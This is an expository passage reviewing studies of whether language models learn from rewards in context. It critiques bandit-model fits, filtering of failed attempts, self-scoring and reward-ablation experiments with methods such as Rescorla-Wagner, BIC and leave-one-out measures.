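After a model has played an ordinary game, the researcher can no longer choose a record that separates the rival rules, but can calculate how probable the model's choices would have been under each rule. A program starts with a value for each arm and goes through the recorded game one round at a time. In each round, it uses the softmax formula to calculate the probability of the model's choice, then updates the value of the chosen arm with the reward the model received. The product of these probabilities over the whole game is the likelihood. The program repeats this with other learning rates and values of β to find the settings that give the highest likelihood.

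Suppose a model produced the record from the earlier worked example, where choosing B gave a reward of 1 and the player then chose A five times for rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and β = 5, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the five choices of A probabilities of 22%, 8%, 4%, 28% and 9%. If the first choice had a probability of one half, the likelihood of the whole record is about 0.000009. Other settings can raise the likelihood, but not above the 1/64, or 0.016, that coin-tossing would give. A's value never rises above B's at any learning rate, so each choice of A has a probability of at most one half.

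A copier that repeats its last choice with a probability of 0.8 has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.041, more than twice the value learner's best. The comparison therefore favours copying, but it could show this only because it included a copier. If the researcher had compared two kinds of value learner, one would have come out ahead or they would have tied, and neither result would have shown that a copier does better.

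A rule with more adjustable settings can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so researchers penalise the extra settings. Schubert and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of settings, N the number of choices and L the likelihood. Lower is better. For a game of 96 choices, each additional setting has to make the choices about ten times more probable to earn its place. They then converted the scores into a probability for each rule. These probabilities add up to 1 across the rules in the comparison, so a rule can score 0.93 and still be a poor description if its only rival is worse.

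### Good and bad surprises

Schubert and colleagues tested whether Claude v1.3 learned equally from good and bad surprises. They fitted the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule and a version with separate learning rates for rewards above and below the expected value. Over 50 runs of the casino game, the version with two rates had an average probability of 0.93. Its learning rate was 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. People playing the same game in an earlier experiment also learned more from good surprises than from bad ones, but the difference was smaller.

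A player with these rates would nearly always stay with the first machine that paid out. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and a machine's value starts at 0.5, one win raises that value to 0.94. It then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5.

In a second experiment, the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid. For the machine Claude had not chosen, bad news now counted for more than good news. A simpler rule fitted the choices even better, with one learning rate for outcomes that supported the choice just made and another for outcomes that went against it. The rate was higher for supporting outcomes, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias.

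In some games in the third experiment, another player made half of the visits, which the record described in lines such as "someone else played Machine H". Claude learned from these visits, since including them lowered its final regret from 0.07 to 0.02. The best-fitting rule had rates of 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones after Claude's own choices, but a single rate for both when Claude observed the other player's outcomes. So a model appears to learn in a more balanced way when it only observes than when it chooses.

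A player that learns equally from good and bad news but tends to repeat its own choices could also produce all three results. If it stays with a machine after a loss, a rule that leaves out repetition can fit that choice only by giving the loss little weight. If it also stays after good news about the other machine, the rule has to give that news little weight too. The other player in the third experiment sampled both machines equally often, so those visits contained no habit that could look like uneven learning. Schubert and colleagues compared only value-learning rules, so their analysis cannot exclude this explanation. They acknowledge that some additional process might be producing the pattern.

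The researchers also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much reward as possible in these games, and the same asymmetries appeared. This suggests that uneven learning can be part of playing well and is not necessarily a defect of language models. The result is weaker evidence against the possibility that the asymmetries reflect a tendency to repeat earlier choices, because the researchers analysed the networks with the same set of value-learning rules.

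### Values relative to the alternatives

A learning rule also needs to specify what counts as a large reward. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested whether models remember how much an option paid or how its payout compared with that of the option beside it. In one of five tasks, eight slot machines were grouped into four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. During training, the model chose a machine from one of these pairs each time and saw both payouts. It then chose a machine from every possible pair without further feedback.

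The informative choices are those such as the one between an $18 machine that was the better of its pair and a $21 machine that was the worse of its pair. Someone who remembers the dollar amounts takes the $21 machine, while someone who remembers only which machine was better in each pair takes the $18 one. An ideal player would choose the machine with the higher relative standing in 62.5% of the test choices. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, did so in 72% of choices on average, and in 93% when the prompt also explicitly compared the payouts in each round.

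Across all five tasks, these comparisons raised accuracy on the familiar pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered accuracy in the later test from 77% to 73%. Hayes and colleagues found that in four tasks with the comparisons, and in two without them, the models favored options for their relative standing more often than an ideal chooser would.

To describe this, they fitted rules in which the value of a reward is

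(1 − ω) × absolute + ω × relative.

The absolute part places the reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest reward so far. The relative part uses only the current round, so the better of two payouts scores 1 and the worse scores 0. The average fitted ω, the weight on the relative part, was 0.13 with the plain record and 0.26 with the comparisons. If rewards have ranged from $12 to $39, then $18 scores 0.22 on the absolute scale and $21 scores 0.33. But if $18 was the better payout in its round and $21 the worse in its own, then at ω = 0.26 the $18 machine ends up with a value of about 0.42 and the $21 machine with 0.25. In this example, any ω above 0.1 reverses the correct order.

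None of Hayes and colleagues' eight rules was a copying rule, although all of them allowed for a preference for the machine listed first. This matters because a good player will have chosen the $18 machine often during training and the $21 machine rarely. If the record marks the player's own choices, a copier will also prefer the $18 machine, just as habit could favour the pentagon over the circle in the human experiment with shapes. Hayes and colleagues noticed a related problem. A rule with purely absolute values reproduced part of the bias if it had unequal learning rates, because a player with such rates tends to repeat its earlier choices. The rule did not reproduce all of the bias, so the relative part of the value did help explain it.

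The prompt's wording may explain another part of the bias. A prompt that explicitly compares the payouts already identifies the winner of each round, so a model can follow those comparisons without forming values for the options. In earlier work, the same researchers almost eliminated the bias by telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. The dollar amounts were already in the context, but whether the models used them depended on the prompt. This makes it doubtful that the choices follow one fixed learning rule.

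### Comparisons with people

Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In random exploration, a player's choices are simply less consistent, whereas in directed exploration the player seeks out options it knows little about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured both with a rule in which the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to

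exp(β[Q + φS + ρL]).

Q is the arm's estimated reward and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. L is 1 if the player chose this arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration, a high φ more directed exploration, and a high ρ more repetition.

Prediction errors update Q as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but the learning rate falls as the player sees more rewards from an arm and becomes more certain of its average. The learning rate equals S²/(S² + σ²), where S² is the variance of the player's belief about the arm's average and σ² is the variance of single rewards around that average. In the simpler of the two tasks, the arms' averages had a variance of 100 and single rewards had a variance of 10. A player who knew this would use a learning rate of 0.91 for the first reward from an arm, 0.48 for the second and 0.32 for the third.

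This simpler task had two arms and lasted ten rounds, and Zhang and colleagues already had data from 45 people who had played it. Models that answered without reasoning first, such as GPT-4o-mini, showed more random and less directed exploration than people. Reasoning generally reduced random exploration and increased directed exploration. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, showed less random and more directed exploration than people when run on its high setting.

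The claim that o3-mini exceeded people needs some care, because whether the model seems to explore a lot or a little depends on which rule the researcher fits. It chose the arm with the higher average so far in about 95% of rounds, compared with 89% for people. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a second rule, which measures how quickly exploration fades as the player gains experience of an arm. By that measure, o3-mini explored too little and settled too early on whichever arm was ahead. The results from the two rules can both be true, since a player may try both arms early and then stop exploring.

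In the harder task, the average rewards of four arms drifted over 300 rounds, so a neglected arm could become the best. The 31 human players had lower regret than both the models and the standard bandit algorithms, which assume the averages stay fixed. Reasoning lowered the models' regret considerably, especially for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but the reasoning models still showed almost no directed exploration. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ was negative with or without written reasoning, which means they avoided the arms they knew least about.

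Zhang and colleagues tested repetition only in combination with value learning. They compared a rule based on values alone, one that added uncertainty, and one that added both uncertainty and repetition. The best-fitting rule differed from model to model.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from using it. Their players faced four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time, and the other three showed red and green equally often. After two to 15 presses, the player had to name the unusual button. The presses earned nothing, and only the final answer counted.

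One red result raises the probability that a button is the unusual one from 25% to 37.5%, while one green result lowers it to about 6%. A player's belief should therefore change more after bad news (green) than after good news (red), so unequal updating is not in itself a bias.

The best possible player would name the right button in 68% of games. People were right in about 61%, and the best models did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how much of each player's shortfall came from poor sampling of evidence and how much from wrong conclusions. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than people. This agrees with the bandit results, where recent models were better at averaging rewards than at exploring.

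The study also has the best safeguard against mistaking repetition for belief, because the experimenters covered up to three of the four buttons in each round. When its favourite button is covered, a player that only repeats its earlier choices has nothing to repeat, but a player with beliefs about all four buttons can choose the most probable one still available. The fitted rule included a tendency to repeat the last press, which was strongest in several of the weaker models and usually declined when the models used reasoning.

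This rule predicted new choices better than a simple baseline for all 38 players and conditions. But the baseline used only how often each player chose each button overall, not the record, so it was a weaker test than a real copying model would have been. The study is also better evidence about beliefs than about reward expectancy, because a red result earned no reward.

### What a good fit can show

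Zhang and colleagues tested their rule on algorithms whose decision methods they knew. They generated games with UCB, Thompson sampling and a mostly greedy algorithm that sometimes chooses at random, then fitted the rule to these games as if a person had played them. They correctly found strong directed exploration in UCB. But they also found a tendency to repeat choices in all three algorithms, although none has such a tendency built in. The algorithms repeat choices only because the arm with the best estimate often stays the same from one round to the next. A repetition term in a fitted rule is therefore weak evidence of copying, just as unequal learning rates are weak evidence of how a model treats good and bad news.

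Zhang and colleagues also simulated 100 players who followed the rule exactly, and the fitting procedure recovered the right settings. This supports the procedure but doesn't show that a language model follows the rule. They accept this, and describe the fitted numbers as a projection of the model's choices onto terms that people can interpret.

Schubert et al. and Hayes et al. both ran their models at temperature 0, so the randomness in the fitted softmax rule measures how often the rule fails to predict the model's choices. It does not show that the model was choosing at random.

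Choice data also cannot show whether a frozen model computes prediction errors. A person has to carry something in memory from one round to the next, but a frozen model can reread all its past rewards. It could therefore recalculate the Rescorla-Wagner value for every answer as a weighted average, without ever computing a prediction error. Its choices would be exactly the same as those of a player who stores a value and corrects it after each reward.

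A model that calculates the average reward as it answers might still have a reward expectancy at that moment, since the estimate comes from past rewards and guides the choice. A good fit shows that choices vary with past rewards roughly as the rule predicts. This is enough to reject a pure copier if the comparison included one and it fit worse, but the studies of Claude v1.3 and of relative values did not include one.

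Values fitted to a model's choices can also guide a search for related activity inside the model. Work on Llama 3 70B took this approach, starting with a fit of Q-learning, a close relative of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Hayes and colleagues made a first attempt with Gemma 7B, which had only been pretrained, by examining its last layer just before it chose a machine. With explicit comparisons in the prompt, the difference in relative value between the two machines predicted the activity of 72% of the units, compared with 3% for the plain record. The model also chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time when given explicit comparisons, so some of this activity could reflect the answer it was about to give.

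Guiomar and colleagues tracked the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, through a game in which the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. With high reasoning effort, the activity moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A, a little after the evidence had shifted. With low effort, it stayed near the pattern for C. The fitted rule had predicted both results. But this was a single example game, and the patterns represented choices rather than the beliefs behind them. Guiomar and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational and suggest altering the activity directly, as a stronger test, to see whether the choices change.

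## Can rewards alone improve a model's answers on larger tasks?

A bandit has only a few arms, but on larger tasks a model has to find an answer among dozens of labels or countless possible texts. Two studies report large improvements on such tasks when frozen models learn from rewards alone. But in one study, a program removed the failed attempts from the record before the model saw it. In the other, the prompt included instructions for using the scores, and on two of the tasks the model also did the scoring.

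### Classification as a bandit

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, turned text classification into a contextual bandit problem. Their datasets include Banking77, which has bank customers' questions in 77 categories, such as "declined transfer", and CLINC150, which has 150 categories. Each round, the model reads a new question and names a category, and a program says whether the answer is right. The prompt doesn't list the categories. The reply is in words, such as "'declined transfer' is the correct answer! Good job!", but it carries no more information than a 1 or a 0.

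Monea and colleagues compared three ways of building the context. Naive adds every attempt, with its question, answer and feedback. Naive+ adds only correct attempts. Stochastic also uses only correct attempts, but for each question it draws a new random sample, including each stored attempt with probability 0.1. After 500 correct attempts, the context contains about 50 of them, and most of these change from one question to the next.

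With the failures removed, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, improved from 6.2% to 72.2% correct on Banking77. With the Naive procedure, which keeps the failures in the context, learning broke down. An earlier account of the same work, *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, attributes this to poor exploration. The random selections in Stochastic address that problem, because a different prompt can lead to a different answer. But Naive+ also succeeds, and it differs from Naive only in leaving out the failures, so the failures must cause much of the breakdown. A model that starts at 6.2% gives about 15 wrong answers for every right one, so if it copies answers from its context, it will mostly copy mistakes.

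Leaving out the failures discards little information when there are many labels. If all 77 categories are equally likely, a right answer provides log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits, of information about the question's category. A wrong answer rules out only one category, which provides log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits. The same filter would discard much more information in a task with only two options.

The models could also learn when Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless labels. A model's training can help it match a question about a refused payment to "declined transfer", but not to an arbitrary label. The models learned nothing with these labels when they received no rewards, so the information about which label fits which kind of question must have come from the rewards.

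### Who does the reinforcing?

Even so, the model itself may not have learned from the rewards. Reinforcement makes successful behaviour more likely and unsuccessful behaviour less likely, and in Naive+ and Stochastic a program does this by choosing what goes back into the context. Suppose the model puts "Why was my payment refused?" under "declined transfer". The program marks the answer correct and stores it. When another customer asks why a transfer did not go through, the context contains a similar question with its correct category, so the model can answer as it would in ordinary in-context learning from solved examples.

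If the first answer had been wrong, the program would have dropped it, and the model would never have had to respond to a failure. Every attempt the model sees comes with the same praise, so it can't learn anything by comparing rewards and may only need to copy those attempts.

This objection also applies when the labels are meaningless. A model guessing blindly among 77 labels is right about once in 77 tries, and each correct guess gives it one more correct example to copy.

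Monea and colleagues reply that the model must still find the successes itself, whereas in ordinary in-context learning somebody supplies the right answers. This difference makes the method useful wherever checking an answer is easier than providing one. But finding successes takes only varied guesses and a program that recognises the right ones. Monea and colleagues also concede that exploration combined with filtering lets ordinary in-context learning produce the improvement.

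Their ablation results are slightly more favorable to the model. The table shows the accuracy Stochastic reached in runs that started at 17.2% on Banking77 and 24.6% on CLINC150.

| Feedback and filtering | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Inverted rewards | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| True rewards, failures kept | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| True rewards, successes only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

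Accuracy still rose by 11 to 20 percentage points when rewards were missing or inverted, so Monea and colleagues go too far in calling these gains negligible. However, most of the gain from correct rewards disappeared. Attempts without rewards may help a little because they show the model the questions and the names it has been using.

Without rewards, the program cannot filter the attempts, so both right and wrong ones go back into the context. Both also went back in some of the runs with true rewards. Those runs scored 15 points higher on Banking77 and 19 points higher on CLINC150 than the runs without rewards, which indicates how much the model gains from reading the feedback. Some of this gain could be copying, because the praise repeats the name of the right category. Removing the failures added another 20 and 23 points. These figures suggest that the program's filtering helped at least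 as much as the model's reading of the feedback.

### Keeping the failures and the scores

Song and colleagues keep both failed and successful attempts in the context, so filtering out failures cannot explain their results. Their Preset version alternates between instructions to explore and to exploit. They also tested an Autonomous version, whose prompt offers both options every round and lets the model choose.

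They compared these prompts with several other ways of using repeated attempts. Best-of-N takes many independent answers and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, and in Reflexion it writes notes about what went wrong. The table gives the best results reached so far, averaged over problems, for the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out simple science experiments. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played the Game of 24, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini played ScienceWorld.

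| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Preset | 90% | 88 |
| Autonomous | 84% | 87 |

In the creative writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences. Another language model compared the results in pairs and preferred the text from Song and colleagues' method in 59% of comparisons with Reflexion, 86% with Self-Refine and 94% with Best-of-N, where 50% would mean equal quality.

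The results in competition mathematics were less consistent. Song and colleagues' method raised the share of problems that Qwen3-32B solved without its reasoning mode from 23% to 47% on AIME, an American school competition, and from 9% to 33% on HMMT, a harder one. But Self-Refine reached 43% on AIME, a difference of about one problem in 30. Across four models or modes tested on both competitions, the method beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion in four of the eight cases, tied with the better of them in three and did worse in one.

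The comparison with the unaided model also gives their method an advantage. In mathematics, a separate reward model scored the answers, and the dataset included the true answers. When an earlier answer is shown with a high score, the model only has to repeat it. A better baseline would make the same number of attempts and keep the highest-scoring answer, but the mathematics comparison doesn't include one.

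### Best so far and current attempt

The figures for the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld come from a running maximum. After each round, Song and colleagues take the best result so far on each problem, and then average these results over all problems. This curve can't fall, and it rises even if the model learns nothing. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the expected share of problems solved at least once after k attempts would be

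1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems with one attempt and a simple prompt. With p = 0.06 and k = 50, the formula gives 95%, more than Preset achieved. But Best-of-N solved only 49%, even though Song and colleagues let it use the true check of correctness to pick its best answer. The chance of success evidently varies widely between problems, and for about half of them, GPT-4.1 hardly ever finds a solution without seeing its earlier attempts. Preset therefore did better than repeated independent attempts would explain.

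However, Preset could have gained this advantage by avoiding repetition. Separate attempts can repeat the same mistake, while a model that sees all its earlier answers and must produce a different one tries a wider range. Song and colleagues tested this by always instructing the model to explore and leaving out the rewards. The running maximum was then much lower than with their full method, which is good evidence that variety doesn't fully explain the advantage.

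They also plot the quality of the current attempt, which, unlike the running maximum, can fall. In the Game of 24, this curve goes up and down as the instructions alternate, but Preset still has the highest success rate. In creative writing, the judge compared the 50th text from Preset, not the best of the 50. Preset's coherence score kept improving over another 50 rounds, while Self-Refine's levelled off and then declined. The improvement is therefore not just a result of plotting the running maximum.

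Limiting the record to the three latest attempts made the results worse, so the model was using older material in the context. Copying good attempts could also explain this result, because a shorter record can drop those attempts. Always giving the instruction to exploit worked about as well as the two main versions, as long as the prompt included the rewards, so the instruction to explore is not essential.

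Setting every reward to zero also lowered performance. Of these tests, this one most directly examines the role of the scores, but it does more than remove the information in them. Zeros mark every attempt as worthless, including the good ones, which could lead the model to abandon an approach that was working. Shuffling the true scores among the attempts would have been a better test, because the prompt would then contain the same numbers but no useful link between answers and rewards.

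### When the model marks its own work

In the Game of 24 and creative writing, GPT-4.1 scored its own answers using a separate prompt. For the Game of 24, it judged after each step whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and gave 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". A program checked the final answers for the published results, but the model did not receive the outcome of this check.

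When GPT-4.1 scores its own answers, the scores can only add what it already knew or could work out when asked to judge instead of solve. This can still be useful, and Song and colleagues appeal to the common view that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. They also expect self-scoring to have a lower performance ceiling than outside rewards. But the result shows that a model can use its own judgement, which is different from learning through experience which answers earn outside rewards.

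Self-scoring also makes a reward expectancy hard to detect. A model that can grade an answer may be able to predict the grade without using past rewards. If it then avoids an answer that would score badly, the expectation could come entirely from its general knowledge of arithmetic or prose rather than from the record of attempts.

In the Game of 24, each step of an attempt also gets its own score. In one example from the prompt, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model had calculated 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, and finally 6 + 4 = 10, for scores of 3, 3 and 0. The scores show that only the last step was wrong, and the model can reach 24 by multiplying 6 by 4 instead of adding them. This is easier than learning from one score per attempt because the step scores locate the mistake, as an error message would.

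ScienceWorld avoids self-scoring because the game awards points for completing parts of the task, but the context contains more than rewards. In a sample record where the task is to change the state of water, going to the bathroom earned 3 points and focusing on the water in the toilet earned 66, so a model could get most of the available points by repeating those two actions. The record also includes the game's replies, such as "No known action matches that input", which are verbal feedback about which commands to avoid. A model could therefore improve on this task by using the scores, the replies and repetition together.

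### Abstracts the model had never read

Song and colleagues designed another test to exclude knowledge the model already had. They took 30 scientific papers published after the end of GPT-4.1 mini's training data, gave the model only the titles and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version, a measure called ROUGE-recall. The best of 1,024 separate attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With the scores in its context, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

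This is stronger evidence than the Game of 24, because the reward came from a text the model had never seen. Since the best of 1,024 attempts scored so much lower, luck over 200 rounds is a poor explanation. But ROUGE-recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a model could raise its score without using the rewards, by writing longer abstracts or combining the vocabulary of all its earlier attempts. Song and colleagues ran their reward ablations on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld, so it is unclear how much of the gain on abstracts depends on true rewards.

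Song and colleagues also tested whether rewards affect the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how much each part of the earlier text influences what comes next. They gave the model prompts with five earlier texts, each randomly labelled with a reward of 1 or 10, and compared the attention each text received with the attention it received when every reward was 1. In 597 of 2,048 heads, the change in attention correlated with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of those 597 heads, 249 attended more to texts with high rewards and 348 to texts with low ones.

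Because the labels were random, the quality of the texts cannot explain the pattern, so the reward numbers do affect the model's attention. The effect in each head may be tiny, however. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant but explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The test also measured attention to finished texts, so it doesn't show whether the model used the rewards to write a better one.

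### Rewards by majority vote

*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work without true answers or an outside scorer. For each test question, the program finds similar questions, also without known answers. The model answers each of these eight times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The program then tells the model whether each attempt matches that answer, and the model writes feedback on its own reasoning. With all of this in the context, the model answers the original question several times, and the program takes the most common answer as final.

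Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME problems from 2024, and from 34.8% to 55.3% on AMC, an easier competition. These gains can't be attributed to rewards alone, because the setup also included related questions, written feedback, a final vote and, after a wrong answer, an instruction to find the reason for the mistake.

The majority answer was right on only 16.6% of the AIME problems, yet 71.7% of the reward messages were correct. Jiang and colleagues call this the "lucky reward". If the true answer is 204, the majority answer is 113 and the model's attempt is 72, the program compares 72 with 113 and correctly marks the attempt wrong. They believe this makes the signal reliable enough to learn from. But if a model solves 7.9% of the problems, a program that marked every attempt wrong would be correct about 92% of the time, and its messages would not distinguish good attempts from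 bad ones.

Jiang and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B false rewards. In one comparison, accuracy stayed between 70% and 71.5% with real rewards and was mostly below 69% with false ones. Even with false rewards, the model was more accurate than it was unaided. So correct rewards helped, but part of the gain came from the rest of the procedure. Accuracy also dropped in the later rounds, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to noisy and contradictory material building up in the context.

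### The duck test

Song and colleagues defend the name "reinforcement learning" with what they call a duck test, which infers what something probably is from how it behaves. They list several signs expected of a reinforcement-learning algorithm: the model's rewards go up, it both explores and exploits, it improves as the context grows, and it gets worse when the context is short or the rewards are missing.

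The argument is reasonable if "reinforcement learning" is just a name for this pattern of behaviour. It is much weaker as an explanation of the improvement, because other processes produce most of the same behaviour. A model that copies good examples also does better with a longer record, and one that only follows the prompt's instructions also explores and exploits. Rising scores don't favour any of these explanations, since all of them predict the rise.

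The drop without rewards is the most informative result, because a model that copied attempts regardless of their scores would not show it. A model that follows instructions might still show it, because the prompt asks for an answer that will earn a higher reward, and the model can't tell which attempts to build on when every reward is zero. The drop is also disputed. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) altered the rewards in prompts of this kind and found that the improvement hardly changed.

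## Does the improvement come from the rewards or from the attempts shown with them?

An older finding about ordinary in-context learning suggests that feedback in the context can matter less than expected. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 language models solved examples of tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text usually lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples had evidently helped by showing the models what the task was and which labels it used. The models had already learned in training which label suited which sentence.

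Random labels are a mild test, however. With only two labels, about half are right by chance, so they don't teach a wrong rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues instead reversed the labels, so that every "positive" became "negative". The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly gave the reversed answer. Smaller models rarely dropped below chance. Training to follow instructions also made models less likely to adopt reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-trained versions did no worse than guessing.

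*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes recognising a familiar task from learning a new one. To test learning alone, it replaces the labels with symbols that have no earlier connection to the texts. Performance on this test improved with larger models and more examples, while recognition did not.

Small models still have this limitation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, and none ever answered correctly according to the reversed meanings. However, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. The two results are compatible, because contradictory examples can worsen a model's answers without teaching it the opposite rule.

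If rewards work like labels, altering them should have little effect on a small model that can already do the task. The comparison is imperfect because a label is the answer the model has to produce, while a reward only evaluates an answer already in the context. A model can copy that answer without using the reward.

### Flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues tested this directly. Their study, which also appears under the title *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, reports results on three benchmarks, although its abstract mentions four. The three are ScienceWorld and two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of automatic tests that a program passes.

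In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model from 2026, tried each Python problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task ten times. The prompt included earlier attempts at the same task, at most ten for Python. Kwon and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt: with true rewards, with rewards flipped so that the best attempt had the lowest score, with random rewards, and with no rewards. The model did clearly better with all four than when it saw no earlier attempts, and the four performance curves nearly coincided. On the Python problems, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

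This is strong evidence that most of the improvement didn't require true rewards, but weaker evidence that rewards did nothing. On HumanEval+, programs passed 3.7 percentage points more of the tests with true rewards than with none, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6 to +13.0, which is compatible with no effect and with a useful one. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't prove the effect is zero. They also report no such test comparing true and flipped rewards, although flipping is the strongest change they made.

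Each run in this experiment builds its own record, so the attempts in the context differ between conditions. To remove this difference, Kwon and colleagues ran a second version in which the model saw the same five attempts whatever rewards came with them. They tested six models on 30 problems from each Python collection, giving 360 problem-model pairs.

In 213 model-problem pairs, the attempts with true rewards brought no improvement over an empty context. In 133, they helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. True rewards beat the empty context and both kinds of false reward in only 14 pairs. No model had more than two such problems out of 30 in either collection.

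These counts exaggerate the case against rewards, because a tie is counted as evidence that the reward didn't matter. If rewards had no effect and ties never happened, true rewards would come first among the three versions by luck at least a third of the time, or in at least 49 of the 147 improved pairs. They came first in only 14. Unless true rewards do harm, there must have been many ties, which are likely on short problems that a model solves either every time or never. If a model passes all the tests with true, random and flipped rewards alike, the problem is too easy to show whether rewards help.

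When the record could grow, half of the improvement on MBPP+ counted as sensitive to reward, which is not far above the third expected by luck. Neither this count nor the other one measures how much the rewards contributed.

### The leave-one-out measure

Kwon and colleagues also measured how strongly one attempt in the context affects what the model writes next. They took an attempt *a* from a context with ten attempts and calculated

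ΔLOO(a) = log p(a | task, all ten attempts) − log p(a | task, the other nine),

averaged over the tokens of the attempt, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Here p is the probability that the model would write *a* as its next answer. A positive value means that seeing the attempt makes the model more likely to write it again.

They did this twice for each Python problem, once with the lowest-reward attempt and once with the highest-reward attempt. They also had Qwen-3.5-9B write 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt in question, which they call replay.

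| What the context contains | ΔLOO, worst attempt | ΔLOO, best attempt | Replay, worst attempt | Replay, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, this attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, this attempt last | 0.466 | 0.239 | 3.2% | 13.2% |
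| True rewards, five extra copies of it | 0.433 | 0.250 | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| True rewards, model writes a short thought first | 0.434 | 0.162 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Showing the worst attempt without any reward raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding a reward changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14%. Kwon and colleagues therefore conclude that the attempts matter far more than the rewards.

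The 14% figure compares a false reward with no reward. Comparing a true reward with a false one instead changes the value for the worst attempt by 0.114, which is 27% of 0.416. Showing the best attempt without a reward raised its replay by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2 points. All of these changes are in the direction we would expect if the model were learning from reward.

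But differences of one or two percentage points in replay rates may not be meaningful. When the context contained only attempts at a different problem, the model reproduced the worst attempt in 4.7% of its programs, more often than when the context included that attempt. The study also reports inconsistent figures for replay of the best attempt with a flipped reward, giving 1.6% in the main text and 2.4% in the appendix.

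The effect of position is too large to dismiss. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context, with its reward unchanged, raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in the appendix). Kwon and colleagues take this as further evidence for imitation. But a model that simply copied the latest attempt would also replay the worst attempt more often when it came last, and that hardly happened. Likewise, five extra copies raised the replay rate to 22.8% for the best attempt but only to 3.5% for the worst. This differs from the frequency bias of the smallest Gemma 2 model, which repeated a common choice even when its reward was low.

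So Qwen-3.5-9B copied a recent or frequent attempt mainly when the attempt was good. It may have identified good attempts from their rewards or from the programs themselves. Putting the best attempt last and flipping its reward would distinguish these explanations, but Kwon and colleagues changed position and reward only separately.

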